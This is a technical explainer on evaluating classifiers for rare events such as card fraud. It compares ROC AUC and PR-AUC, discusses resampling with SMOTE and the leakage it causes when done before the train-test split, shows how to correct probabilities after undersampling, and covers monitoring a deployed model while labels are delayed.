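When a model ranks a negative just above a positive, swapping the two raises ROC AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but the gain in PR-AUC depends on their position. With 1,000 positives, swapping the top two cases raises PR-AUC by 0.0005. Moving the 800th positive from rank 5,751 to rank 5,750 raises it by about 0.00000002, some 20,000 times less.

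Correcting a higher-scoring mistake tends to raise PR-AUC more than correcting a lower-scoring one, and this tendency is very strong in most useful rankings. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that it always holds, but there are exceptions because the gain depends on the precision at that point as well as the rank. For example, if a ranking starts with ten negatives, followed by eleven positives, one negative and one positive, swapping ranks 22 and 23 raises PR-AUC more than swapping ranks 10 and 11.

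"A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance" recommends ROC AUC when the use is unknown or when missing a positive case would do serious harm. It recommends PR-AUC when false alarms must be kept low and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests. It also reports finding 424 papers that claimed PR-AUC was better for imbalanced data, 167 of them without a citation.

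Researchers still disagree about ROC AUC. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the journal version of the review by Van Calster and colleagues, lists it among its essential measures. In the preprint, they saw "no grounds" for calling it misleading and criticised PR-AUC for ignoring true negatives. In *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data*, Imani, Joudaki and colleagues (2026) compare metrics on three datasets with under 3% positives, including card fraud at 0.17%, and argue that ROC AUC can hide important differences when one kind of error matters more than the other. Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, call it insufficient for imbalanced clinical data, even after rebalancing.

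*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both area-under-the-curve metrics for users who must keep the share of false alarms below a limit. These users should instead measure the highest recall the model can reach within that limit.

McDermott and colleagues are right that rarity alone is no reason to prefer PR-AUC, but it is usually a better guide than ROC AUC for a team that can check only a few of many cases. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Real-world data* reports tests on card payments of which about 0.25% were fraudulent. Training random forests on more balanced samples, with one fraud per two genuine payments instead of one per 100, raised ROC AUC from 0.919 to 0.926 but lowered PR-AUC. It also reduced the share of compromised cards among the 100 flagged each day from 25% to 20%, so a team that chose by ROC AUC would have caught about a fifth fewer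 compromised cards. For a team that checks 100 cards a day, measuring that share directly is better than relying on either AUC.

### Groups and test sets with different base rates

The weighting in PR-AUC also affects fairness. Suppose fraud makes up 5% of payments by new customers and 0.1% of payments by long-standing ones. Most high scores will belong to new customers, so improving the ranking among them raises PR-AUC most. McDermott and colleagues prove that if the model is perfectly calibrated for the group with the lower base rate, and that rate approaches zero, the single ranking correction that raises PR-AUC most almost certainly lies entirely within the other group.

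Those conditions are strict, and the evidence from real data is weaker than the theorem. In simulations of two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, selecting changes by PR-AUC favoured the 5% group, and in one version the ranking within the 1% group got worse. On four real datasets, divided by sex and by race, the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates. The bias towards the higher-rate group tended to grow with the difference in base rates, but there were only eight comparisons.

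A bank that only wants to stop as many frauds as possible may not mind this, but a hospital that owes both groups good care should report ROC AUC, recall and calibration separately for each group. It shouldn't compare the groups' PR-AUC values, because a random model would score 0.05 in one group and 0.001 in the other.

PR-AUC also can't be compared directly between test sets with different shares of positives. In the table of invented models, Model B scores 0.74 on balanced data and Model A scores 0.24 at a 1% base rate, yet A has the higher PR-AUC whenever both are tested on the same cases. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports a real example from a contest to detect early signs of cancer in images of the oesophagus. About 12% of the test images were positive. The best PR-AUC was 0.822 on all the images. When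 the organisers resampled them to a realistic ratio of one positive per 100 negatives, the best PR-AUC was 0.532, and a different team achieved it. The overall winner had a ROC AUC of 0.920, but at 90% recall its precision was 32% on all the images and 3.5% on the resampled ones.

Recalculating precision at one fixed base rate makes PR-AUC values more comparable. Another option is the precision-recall-gain curve, which rescales both axes so that a random ranking scores 0 at any base rate. *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for predicting where species live, uses this measure but warns that scores have no lower limit. One model had a median of 0.87 across species and a worst score of −71.6, so a few failures can pull an average far down.

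### Report each month and the uncertainty

Evaluators should report a score for each month as well as the pooled score for the test period, at the threshold or budget in use. If precision falls from 20% to 14% to 8% over three months, the pooled precision may be 14%, but the bank should plan for something nearer 8%. Area under time summarises the monthly scores but doesn't show whether they are rising or falling. Each monthly score should appear with the number of positives for that month, since a handful of cases may cause a sudden fall.

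Confidence intervals should reflect how few positives there are, even when the test set is large. If a model finds all ten positives in a month, true recall could still be as low as 69%, but the usual formula (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) gives an interval of zero width. Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 positives for a validation study.

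Related cases reduce the effective sample size. Suppose the 1,000 frauds come from 200 stolen cards, with five payments each. If the model catches or misses all the payments on a card together, the bank has only 200 independent results, and the margin of error for recall is 5.5 percentage points instead of 2.5. The evaluator can account for this with a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the test set with replacement and recalculates the score on each. The bootstrap should draw whole cards, customers or fraud campaigns, with all their payments, rather than individual payments.

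Jaspers and colleagues sampled individual images, so their intervals are probably too narrow if several images came from the same patient. They also kept every negative image in each sample, which leaves out the uncertainty about false alarms. Even so, the winning team came first in only 60% of the samples.

To compare two models, the evaluator should run both on the same cases and calculate a confidence interval for the difference between their results. Suppose one model catches 800 of 1,000 positives and another catches 820. Each recall has a margin of about 2.5 points, so the two intervals overlap. If only the second model catches 110 of the positives and only the first catches 90, the difference in recall is 2 ± 2.8 points and could be chance. If those counts are 25 and 5, the difference is 2 ± 1.1 points, and the second model is very likely better.

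### Compare with a simple rule and the current system

A score is hard to judge without knowing what a simpler method would achieve. For vulnerabilities, a plain search of the exploit archive beat a trained model. Saito and Rehmsmeier found something similar when they compared programs that look for microRNA genes. On one test set, RNAfold, a general tool that only calculates how stably a molecule folds, had a PR-AUC of 0.670. RNAmicro, which was built for the task, scored 0.559, and the best program scored 0.976.

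A new model should be compared with the current method on the same cases and with the same number of alerts. For example, a bank's current rule, which flags large payments abroad, might catch 350 frauds in 3,000 checks, while the new model catches 600 in the same number of checks. The bank should also count the frauds that both catch. If there are 300, switching to the model would catch 300 frauds that the rule misses and lose 50 that it catches, so the bank might keep the part of the rule that catches those 50.

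Existing labels may favour the current system, because a fraud that only the new model flags counts as a false alarm if nobody has confirmed it. To estimate each system's precision more fairly, investigators can run a trial in which they check a sample of alerts from both systems without knowing which system raised each one.

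## Resample only the training data, then correct the probabilities

Balancing the training data changes what the model learns from, which is legitimate and sometimes useful. The common recipe balances the data before splitting it, so it also changes what the test measures. Even if the developer resamples only the training data after the split, the model's probabilities come out too high, and balancing often doesn't improve the model.

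### How the usual methods work

Suppose the training data are one month of the running example, with 1,000 positives and 99,000 negatives.

**Random undersampling** keeps the 1,000 positives and a random 1,000 of the negatives. Training is fast, but the model never learns from the other 98,000 negatives.

**Random oversampling** keeps every negative and draws positives with replacement until there are 99,000 of them. Each original positive then appears 99 times on average.

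**SMOTE** (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) invents new positives that lie between real ones. To make one, the program

1. picks a real positive, xᵢ
2. finds the five other positives whose features are most similar to it
3. picks one of those five at random, xⱼ
4. draws a random number λ between 0 and 1 and creates the case xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ).

Suppose one fraud is a payment of €200 on a card with four payments that day, its neighbour is a payment of €300 on a card with eight, and λ is 0.25. The synthetic fraud is then a payment of €225 on a card with five. Blending makes less sense for categories such as the shop's country, because there is no value between "Spain" and "Japan", so developers need a variant of SMOTE or some rounding for such features. Blending can also produce combinations that never occur in reality, such as impossible sets of laboratory values.

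Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, counted 34,416 works that cite the original 2002 SMOTE paper, half of them outside computer science.

A developer can also keep the original data and use class weights, which make each error on a positive case count more during training, for example 99 times as much. Another option is to train without weights and flag cases whose predicted probability is above a threshold much lower than 0.5.

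### What goes wrong when resampling comes before the split

Suppose the developer copies each positive 99 times and then splits the pool at random into 80% training and 20% test data. Every positive in the test set will almost certainly have a copy in the training set, so the model can classify all the test positives correctly by memorizing those copies.

Applying SMOTE before the split causes a milder version of the same leak. A synthetic case in the training set may blend two positives, one of which is in the test set, and some synthetic cases end up in the test set themselves. Splitting by date afterwards doesn't help, because a blend of a March fraud and a September fraud contains information from both months, whichever set it goes in. Undersampling before the split copies nothing, but it leaves the test set with the wrong class ratio.

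In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) showed how much applying SMOTE before splitting the data can inflate a classifier's score. They generated 10,000 cases with five random features and labelled a random 10% of them positive. Because there was nothing to learn, the ROC AUC should have been about 0.5. It was 0.48 when they applied SMOTE after the split and 0.95 when they applied it before.

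They then looked at research on preterm birth. A public dataset contains electrical recordings of the uterus from 300 pregnancies, of which 38 ended preterm. Of the 24 machine-learning studies they found that used it, many reported near-perfect predictions, and they suspected eleven of oversampling before the split. They rebuilt all eleven methods and ran each in both orders. Six of the studies had reported a ROC AUC for the full set of recordings:

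| Model and oversampling method | Published | Rebuilt, oversampled before the split | Rebuilt, oversampled after the split | Rebuilt, no oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
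| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

(ADASYN is a relative of SMOTE that creates more new cases where positives are hard to tell from negatives.)

When the data are split before oversampling, the average of these six scores falls from 0.97 to 0.55, barely better than guessing. The rebuilt methods may differ from the originals, so this isn't direct proof of what each team did. But Vandewiele and colleagues filled in missing details as favourably as they could, and came close to the published scores only when they oversampled before splitting.

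Oversampling after the split raised the ROC AUC of all eleven methods, by 1.6 to 11 percentage points. This is weak evidence for oversampling, because with 38 positives the standard error of a ROC AUC near 0.5 is about 5 points, and all eleven comparisons use the same few hundred recordings.

The mistake is still common. Intharah and colleagues estimate, from a random sample of 300 applications of SMOTE, that 37% resample the whole dataset before splitting it. They also examined 71 studies of resampling methods. In 34 of these, the researchers made clear that they had resampled only the training data, and in 36 they didn't say.

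A reader can sometimes detect the mistake without rebuilding anything. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) proposes checking whether the published scores are arithmetically possible, and uses the preterm-birth papers as an example. If a study tests its model once on each of the 38 real positives, overall recall can be 36/38 = 94.7% or 37/38 = 97.4%, but nothing in between. A study that reports 96% must have tested its model on other data, perhaps including synthetic cases. The check takes more work when a study averages recall over several rounds of cross-validation, because many more values are possible.

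### How to correct the probabilities

Balancing the training data makes positives more common than they are in practice, so the model's predicted probabilities are too high. After random undersampling, a short formula corrects them.

Take a large group of similar cases whose true probability of being positive is p. The developer keeps every positive but only a random fraction b of the negatives. In the training data, the group therefore contains positives and negatives in the ratio p to b(1 − p), and an accurate model will give it the probability

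s = p / (p + b(1 − p)).

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = b·s / (b·s + 1 − s).

In terms of odds, undersampling divides the number of negatives by 1/b and so multiplies the odds of a positive by 1/b. The correction multiplies them by b again. Balancing the running example 1:1 means keeping one negative in 99, so b = 1/99:

| Model's output, s | Corrected probability, p |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0% |
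| 0.75 | 2.9% |
| 0.90 | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 91% |

A payment with an output of 0.90 is therefore genuine eleven times out of twelve. A bank that flags everything above the default threshold of 0.5 would check payments with as little as a 1% chance of fraud, spending €10 on each of those checks to save €2 on average. If a check is worthwhile only when the chance of fraud is at least 5%, the threshold for the uncorrected output should be 0.84.

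The correction never changes the order of the cases, so it matters only when someone uses the probability itself or compares it with a threshold based on costs.

For logistic regression, the correction is to subtract log(1/b) from the model's constant term, one of the corrections King and Zeng recommended for their data on wars. This is about 4.6 (log 99) at a 1% base rate and 2.2 at 10%. Simulations in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) agree well with the formula. The typical shift needed to make the log-odds from balanced models right on average was at least 4.5 at a 1% base rate and at least 2.1 at 10%.

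### When the formula works and when it doesn't

Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi derive the formula in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?* by assuming that the developer drops negatives at random, regardless of their features. If a bank keeps all its unusual genuine payments but only one in 99 routine ones, no single value of b is correct for all payments. The base rate in use must also match the base rate in the data before undersampling. If it has changed, the developer should multiply the corrected odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old.

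The formula also assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate for the balanced data. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, simulated models that break this assumption in different ways. They compared the formula with methods that learn a correction from 100,000 further cases at the original class ratio. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to the model's outputs. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. They also tried a version of Platt scaling that converts the outputs to log-odds before fitting a flexible curve. The table gives the average error in percentage points when 2.1% of cases are positive.

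| Model's error on the balanced data | Formula | Platt scaling | Log-odds and flexible curve | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Probabilities too close to 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Probabilities too close to 0 or 1 | 2.39 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Small random errors | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

When the model is overconfident, the formula's average error is larger than the base rate. The flexible curve is the safest choice here if there are enough positives, but in simulations with only about 220 to learn from, a straight line fitted to the log-odds usually did better. Ordinary Platt scaling can badly underestimate the highest risks, which a fraud team cares about most.

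SMOTE breaks the formula for another reason. Dropping negatives at random leaves the remaining cases unchanged, but SMOTE adds positives where there were none, so it raises the odds by different amounts for different kinds of case. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested the formula on gradient-boosted trees trained with SMOTE. The test measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed share of positives when cases are grouped by prediction. The error was about the same before the formula was applied (0.090) and after (0.096), while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.026.

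On one dataset, a census sample with 24% positives, the formula more than doubled the error, from 0.035 to 0.082. The error before correction means that SMOTE had raised the average probability by at most 3.5 points. The formula assumes that balancing the classes raises it far more, so it corrected for an increase that had mostly not happened. SMOTE may not be the only reason the formula failed, since these boosted trees were poorly calibrated even without resampling, with an average error of 0.082. Whatever the cause, a developer who uses SMOTE has to learn the correction from real cases.

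### Whether balancing improves the model

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues studied this question for logistic regression, using data on 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant. They trained models on the original data and on data balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. All the models had a ROC AUC of 0.79 to 0.80. At the default threshold of 0.5, the models trained on the original data found only about 30% of the cancers, while those trained on balanced data found roughly 70–75%. Lowering the threshold to 0.19 for the models trained on the original data had about the same effect as balancing, with a similar number of false alarms and without distorting the predicted probabilities.

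That study covered only logistic regression. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, extended the comparison to eight kinds of model and ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. Between 1.9% and 34.9% of cases were positive. They invited the developers of several published models to retrain them, changing only the class ratio of the training data to 1:1.

ROC AUC fell slightly with every method, typically by 0.002 with oversampling, 0.004 with undersampling (a drop that could be due to chance) and 0.01 with SMOTE. The Brier score, for which lower is better, rose by 0.029 to 0.080. In a model for detecting undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of people had, undersampling left ROC AUC at 0.83 but raised the Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184, which is worse than the 0.038 that would result from giving everyone a probability of 4%.

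Much of that damage is the predictable shift in the probabilities, and Andersen and colleagues didn't systematically test how much of it a correction would repair. They also tested only a 1:1 ratio. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that balancing fails to improve the ranking than that it damages the probabilities beyond repair.

Liu judged SMOTE somewhat more favourably. The study used random forests and boosted trees on five public datasets, with 1.9 to 70 negatives per positive, and repeated every test with ten random seeds.

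| Training method | Calibration error | ROC AUC | PR-AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.850 | 0.606 | 0.530 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 | 0.609 | 0.533 |
| Oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 | 0.610 | 0.545 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 | 0.612 | 0.546 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 | 0.585 | 0.555 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 | 0.593 | 0.511 |

SMOTE improved the ranking a little, and Platt scaling corrected the probabilities. But the model lost its small gain in ROC AUC, partly because 30% of the training data was set aside for Platt scaling. The table also lacks the most useful comparison, Platt scaling applied to a model trained on the original data.

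Undersampling did worst on a dataset with 34 positives among 2,417 cases, where the calibration error rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the small training set of about 50 cases, because a control model trained on a random sample of the same size did equally badly. However, that sample was also balanced, so the control can't separate the effect of size from the effect of balancing. The error looks much like the usual upward shift in probabilities caused by balancing. If the average output was about 0.41, the correction formula turns it into roughly 1%, close to the true rate of 1.4%.

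The choice of metric explains much of SMOTE's good reputation. In a benchmark by Intharah and colleagues, SMOTE beat training on the original data in 83.5% of comparisons by G-mean, which combines recall and the false-positive rate at one threshold. It won only 49.7% by ROC AUC and 34.3% by PR-AUC. A model can raise its G-mean by flagging more cases, and SMOTE makes it flag more at the default threshold of 0.5. Random forests and boosted trees had a higher G-mean when the researchers kept the original data and tuned the threshold than when they used SMOTE.

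### Cases where balancing does help

Moving the threshold changes how many cases the model flags, but not how it ranks them. Balancing is therefore worth doing only if it improves the ranking or makes training practical.

Resampling seems to help weaker models more. Intharah and colleagues describe a benchmark of 104 datasets in which SMOTE raised the average ROC AUC of single decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881. The benchmark didn't include strong methods such as boosted trees, and another study they review found that balancing helped weak models but not strong ones.

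Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, makes the case for SMOTE from 45 prediction tasks. Compared with a model at the default threshold, tuning the threshold raised F1 by 0.059 on average, and SMOTE with a tuned threshold raised it by 0.076. The results for each kind of model show where the difference comes from:

| Model | Gain in F1 from a tuned threshold | Gain from SMOTE and a tuned threshold |
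|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.035 | 0.170 |
| Random forest | 0.101 | 0.092 |
| Boosted trees | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.005 |

SMOTE helped the neural network a lot, but the other three models did worse with it than with threshold tuning alone. Thirty of the 45 tasks used artificial data, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real problems.

Musayev found a different pattern on a well-known set of 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. A random forest with no balancing and the default threshold did best, with an F1 of 0.861, and SMOTE lowered its F1 to 0.838. But SMOTE raised the F1 of boosted trees from 0.589 to 0.842 and their ROC AUC from 0.791 to 0.972. Changing the threshold could not have raised the ROC AUC. Plain logistic regression reached a ROC AUC of 0.973 on the same data, so the boosted trees had probably failed to train properly,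 and other settings might also have fixed them.

A milder ratio than 1:1 may work better. The table gives more of the Fraud Detection Handbook's results for random forests on real card payments:

| Frauds to genuine payments in training | PR-AUC | Compromised cards among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original ratio, about 1:400 | 0.080 | 22.7% |
| 1:100 | 0.093 | 25.4% |
| 1:10 | 0.089 | 23.9% |
| 1:1 | 0.069 | 17.7% |

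Keeping about a quarter of the genuine payments gave the best result, and balancing the classes fully was worse than not balancing them at all. The differences were not much larger than the variation between test periods, but the same pattern appeared with a related method, balanced bagging.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' theory suggests why. Undersampling widens the gaps between predicted probabilities for low-risk cases and narrows them for high-risk cases. With b = 1/99, true probabilities of 0.5% and 1% become outputs of 33% and 50%, which are easy to tell apart, while 50% and 60% become 99.0% and 99.3%. A model trained on fewer cases also makes larger errors, so undersampling improves the ranking only where the gaps grow by more than the errors do.

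Gaps grow only below a true probability of (√b − b) / (1 − b). For the Handbook's payments, this is about 5% with full balancing and 33% at a ratio of 1:100. Roughly a fifth to a quarter of the top 100 cards were compromised, so full balancing probably narrowed the gaps between the cases that investigators would check, while the 1:100 ratio still widened most of them. This calculation is rough because it treats cards like payments and assumes that errors are equally large at all risk levels. The Handbook gives another explanation, that training each tree on a different sample makes the trees more varied and reduces overfitting.

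Undersampling can be worth doing just to speed up training, even if it doesn't improve the model's predictions. Slightly worse ranking may be acceptable if faster training lets the bank retrain the model every night.

### The safe order of operations

The developer has to choose the training ratio, like any other setting, without looking at the test set. In 35 of the 71 studies that Intharah and colleagues examined, the researchers instead used results on the evaluation data to choose their own method's settings or the amount of resampling.

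With a waiting time of six months and a model trained on 31 December 2024, a safe procedure is:

1. **Split by date.** Use cases up to December 2023 for training, January to June 2024 for tuning, and January to June 2025 for the test, with the second half of 2024 as the gap.
2. **Resample only the training cases.** The tuning and test periods keep every case at its real class ratio. A developer who uses cross-validation within the training period should set aside each part before resampling the rest.
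3. **Compare several training ratios on the tuning period.** Include the original ratio and class weights, and use the measure that matters in deployment, such as frauds found in 100 checks a day. If the differences are small, keep the original data.
4. **Correct the probabilities.** After random undersampling, apply the formula and check the result against the tuning period. After SMOTE, or if the check fails, fit a correction curve to the tuning period instead.
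5. **Set the threshold on the corrected probabilities.** If the costs are known, they determine it. Otherwise choose it on the tuning period.
6. **Score the test period once,** with everything fixed.

The tuning period needs enough positives for these choices to be reliable. Musayev found that tuning the threshold raised F1 by 0.120 on tasks with 15 to 40 negatives per positive but by only 0.045 on tasks with more than 100, perhaps because too few positives were left to find a good threshold. With only a few dozen positives, a developer should compare just two or three ratios and avoid flexible correction curves.

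Before step 6, the developer may want to retrain the model on all settled cases up to June 2024 to include the newest ones. The formula still applies after retraining, with the new value of b. A fitted curve is less reliable after retraining because it describes the earlier model's errors, and the developer can't check it on the tuning period once those cases are in the training data.

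## Track a deployed model while its labels are pending

Once a model is in use, any score based on settled labels measures past performance. If labels take six months to settle, the most recent month a bank can fully score on 31 December is June. If fraudsters adopted a new trick on 1 July, the bank can't fully score the first affected month until the end of January.

The June figure also measures the model that was running in June. A bank that retrains every month has replaced that model six times by December, so the figure shows how well its retraining procedure worked in June. Averaging over several months makes the figure even less current. A three-month average calculated on 31 December covers April to June, and the midpoint of that period is seven and a half months earlier. A shorter waiting time gives a more recent figure, but the labels behind it are less complete.

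### Test-then-train evaluation and its delayed version

Researchers who study data streams usually use test-then-train evaluation, also called prequential evaluation. The model predicts a case, the evaluator compares the prediction with the true label, and the model then trains on that case before the next one arrives. The evaluator often gives recent results more weight so that the score follows changes in performance.

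This procedure assumes that each label arrives before the next case. For card payments, the bank would need to know within a fraction of a second whether a payment was fraudulent.

Awad and Sengar describe a version for late labels that keeps a queue of pending cases. When a case arrives, the system stores its features, the prediction and the time. When the label arrives, the evaluator scores the stored prediction and the model trains on the case. The evaluator must use the original prediction because, by December, the current model may have trained on other payments from the same fraud campaign. Rescoring a June payment with it could then give a better result than the bank got in June. Storing the model's version and the threshold in force at the time also helps.

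In *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning*, Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues (2024) group the stored predictions into batches and score each batch once it has enough labels. They point out that fraud labels tend to arrive quickly, while most genuine payments get their label only after a fixed period. If a bank scored the predictions whose labels arrived this week, it would mix recent frauds with much older genuine payments.

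They used this procedure on simulated streams and on about 6.5 million bank transfers, of which less than 0.1% were fraudulent. Models that update after every label did no better overall than models retrained in batches, such as XGBoost. One likely reason is that learning from a label immediately helps less when the label is already weeks old.

### Continuous re-evaluation answers a different question

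Some predictions can still change while the label is pending. A security team can reorder its list of vulnerabilities every morning, and a transport company can update the arrival time shown at a bus stop. Grzenda and colleagues use continuous re-evaluation for such predictions, in which the updated model repeatedly makes a new prediction for each pending case until its label arrives.

One method divides each case's waiting period into the same number of parts, for example 100, and calculates accuracy for each part, so a case that waits an hour counts as much as one that waits a day. The result shows how quickly the model corrects its early mistakes as it learns from other cases. The delayed version of test-then-train measures only how good the first prediction was.

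The importance of later predictions depends on the use. At a bus stop, every update may be equally useful, but a bankruptcy forecast is much more useful a year ahead than a day ahead. Grzenda and colleagues propose a weighted average in which part b of B has the weight (1/α)^(b/B). With α = 4, the first prediction has a weight of 1, one made halfway through the wait has 1/2, and the last has 1/4. Evaluating only the last prediction can mislead. In their electricity price data, the method with the highest final accuracy repeated the last known outcome, although the task was to forecast at least 24 hours ahead.

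Amekoe and colleagues consider the method impractical for fraud detection and online credit scoring, where the model can't predict the same case several times. The method also assumes that every label eventually arrives. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) suggests adapting it by scoring only the cases that get a label, but this brings back the problem of selective labels.

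### Does oversampling help when labels are late?

Awad and Sengar used continuous re-evaluation to study oversampling. Late labels could make oversampling harmful, because synthetic positives built from old cases may reinforce a pattern that no longer applies. The researchers tested 15 classifiers, nine of which used resampling, on six synthetic and six real streams. They imposed delays of 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of each real stream's length and re-predicted the pending cases after every 100 new labels. Their main measure was the G-mean, which does not include precision.

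On the synthetic streams, all of which contained a drift, re-evaluation improved every oversampling method. On the real streams, it helped only where the delay had done damage that newer labels could repair:

| Real stream | Drifts detected | Change in G-mean from re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Credit applications (PAKDD) | 0 | Within ±0.01 |
| Card fraud | 1 | Mostly near zero |
| Forest cover | 45 | Up to +0.247 |
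| Network intrusions (KDD Cup) | 64 | Clear gains that grew with the delay |
| Insects | 74 | Within ±0.015 |
| Electricity prices | 76 | Mostly +0.005 to +0.025 |

The number of detected drifts was a poor guide to how much performance could be recovered. The insect data had 74 drifts but almost no performance to recover, so a drift alarm doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become worse.

The researchers then compared each oversampled model with its plain version to see which gained more from re-evaluation. On real data, the oversampled model gained detectably more in only one of nine pairings, which combined a streaming form of SMOTE with naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. Its extra gain in G-mean averaged 0.042. The reported p-value of 0.0001 overstates the evidence, because the 15 comparisons come from five datasets at three delays each. If each dataset counted once,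 the two-sided p-value would be about 0.06 even if all five agreed.

Oversampling may still be useful when labels are late. An oversampled model may make better first predictions and so have less to gain later. On the forest data, the best oversampled model ended with a G-mean of 0.916, compared with 0.893 for the best plain one, though it processed about ten extra cases for every original one. On card fraud, the gap was smaller, with 0.902 for the best oversampled model and 0.897 for the best plain one.

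### Precision can halve while the model stays the same

When a settled score does fall, the cause may lie outside the model. The table compares two ways in which the precision of the running example's model could drop by half:

| | Before | Fraud becomes rarer | Model gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives among 100,000 cases | 1,000 | 470 | 1,000 |
| Positives flagged | 800 | 376 | 800 |
| Negatives flagged | 4,950 | 4,977 | 10,593 |
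| Recall | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% | 10.7% |
| Precision | 13.9% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| F1 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

A bank that tracks only precision or F1 can't tell these two cases apart, and it might retrain a model that works as well as ever. The false-positive rate distinguishes them, and so does the total number of alerts (5,353 in one case and 11,393 in the other), which the bank knows without any labels.

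Prati and de Faria (2026) simulated a similar change in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*. When the share of positives fell from 50% to 5%, F1 dropped from 0.85 to 0.36, while recall and specificity (1 minus the false-positive rate) changed by less than 0.01. They therefore monitor recall and specificity separately, averaging recall over recent positives and specificity over recent negatives.

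In their simulations, a change in the base rate alone caused almost no extra false alarms with this method. A standard detector that monitors the overall error rate raised false alarms in up to 70 percentage points more runs. But a fall in recall takes longer to detect when positives are rare. The method detected a sudden 20-point drop in 19% of runs when about 25 positives followed the change, and in 85% when about 250 did.

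The method did worse on real streams. On two of them, kept in their original order, it raised false alarms in 68–99% of runs because the data were always drifting. With thresholds high enough to stop the false alarms, it had almost no ability to detect the damage the researchers had introduced.

A short monitoring window can also contain no positives, which leaves recall undefined. At a base rate of 1%, this happens in 37% of windows of 100 cases, and a window needs 459 cases to bring the risk below 1%. Empty windows are much more common than this when fraud comes in bursts. Some software reports undefined recall as zero, which looks like a sudden collapse in performance.

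### Count pending cases by their probabilities

Prati and de Faria also estimate current performance before all the labels arrive. If a flagged payment has a calibrated fraud probability of 15%, it counts as 0.15 of a true positive and 0.85 of a false positive. When the label arrives, the evaluator replaces these fractions with the actual result.

The error in the estimate depends on calibration. For true positives, it is the sum of (true label − probability) over the flagged cases still pending, with the label equal to 1 or 0. In the running example, suppose none of this month's labels have arrived. If the 5,750 flagged cases have an average probability of 13.9% and the 94,250 unflagged cases average 0.21%, the estimate is 800 positives caught and 200 missed, which matches the true counts. But if the unflagged cases averaged 0.4%, the estimate would be 377 missed positives and a recall of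 68%. When positives are rare, a tiny calibration error among the unflagged cases can have a large effect on estimated recall.

Calibration mattered just as much in the experiments. Prati and de Faria used 284,807 card payments to simulate a bank that learns the outcome of every approved payment but only a random 10% of the flagged ones. When they replaced the missing labels with the model's raw scores, they estimated an F1 of 0.95, but the true value was 0.012. With calibrated scores, the estimate was 0.011.

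That was a single run without delays. The researchers then repeated the test with 15 random seeds, added delays, and included a second dataset of network intrusions. The table shows the average error of three estimates under one of the delay patterns:

| Method | Card fraud, recall | Card fraud, F1 | Intrusions, recall | Intrusions, precision | Intrusions, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only cases with labels | −0.416 | −0.001 | −0.248 | 0.000 | −0.143 |
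| Fill gaps with calibrated probabilities | −0.140 | −0.010 | −0.004 | −0.090 | −0.049 |
| Weight cases by their chance of a label | −0.004 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Using calibrated probabilities removed almost all of the error in estimated recall for intrusions, but only part of it for card fraud. It also removed only part of the error in precision, specificity and F1, and sometimes increased it. For card fraud, the F1 error of −0.010 was large relative to the true F1 of about 0.014.

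The labelled cases alone gave more accurate estimates of precision, because the checked 10% were a random sample of the flagged payments. Weighting gave the most accurate estimates throughout. A bank that runs its own random audit should therefore use weighting, and use the probabilities only for cases whose labels are merely late. Weighting still needs enough positives. When the researchers gave recent payments so much weight that only about two frauds counted, the weighted estimate of recall for card fraud became very unreliable.

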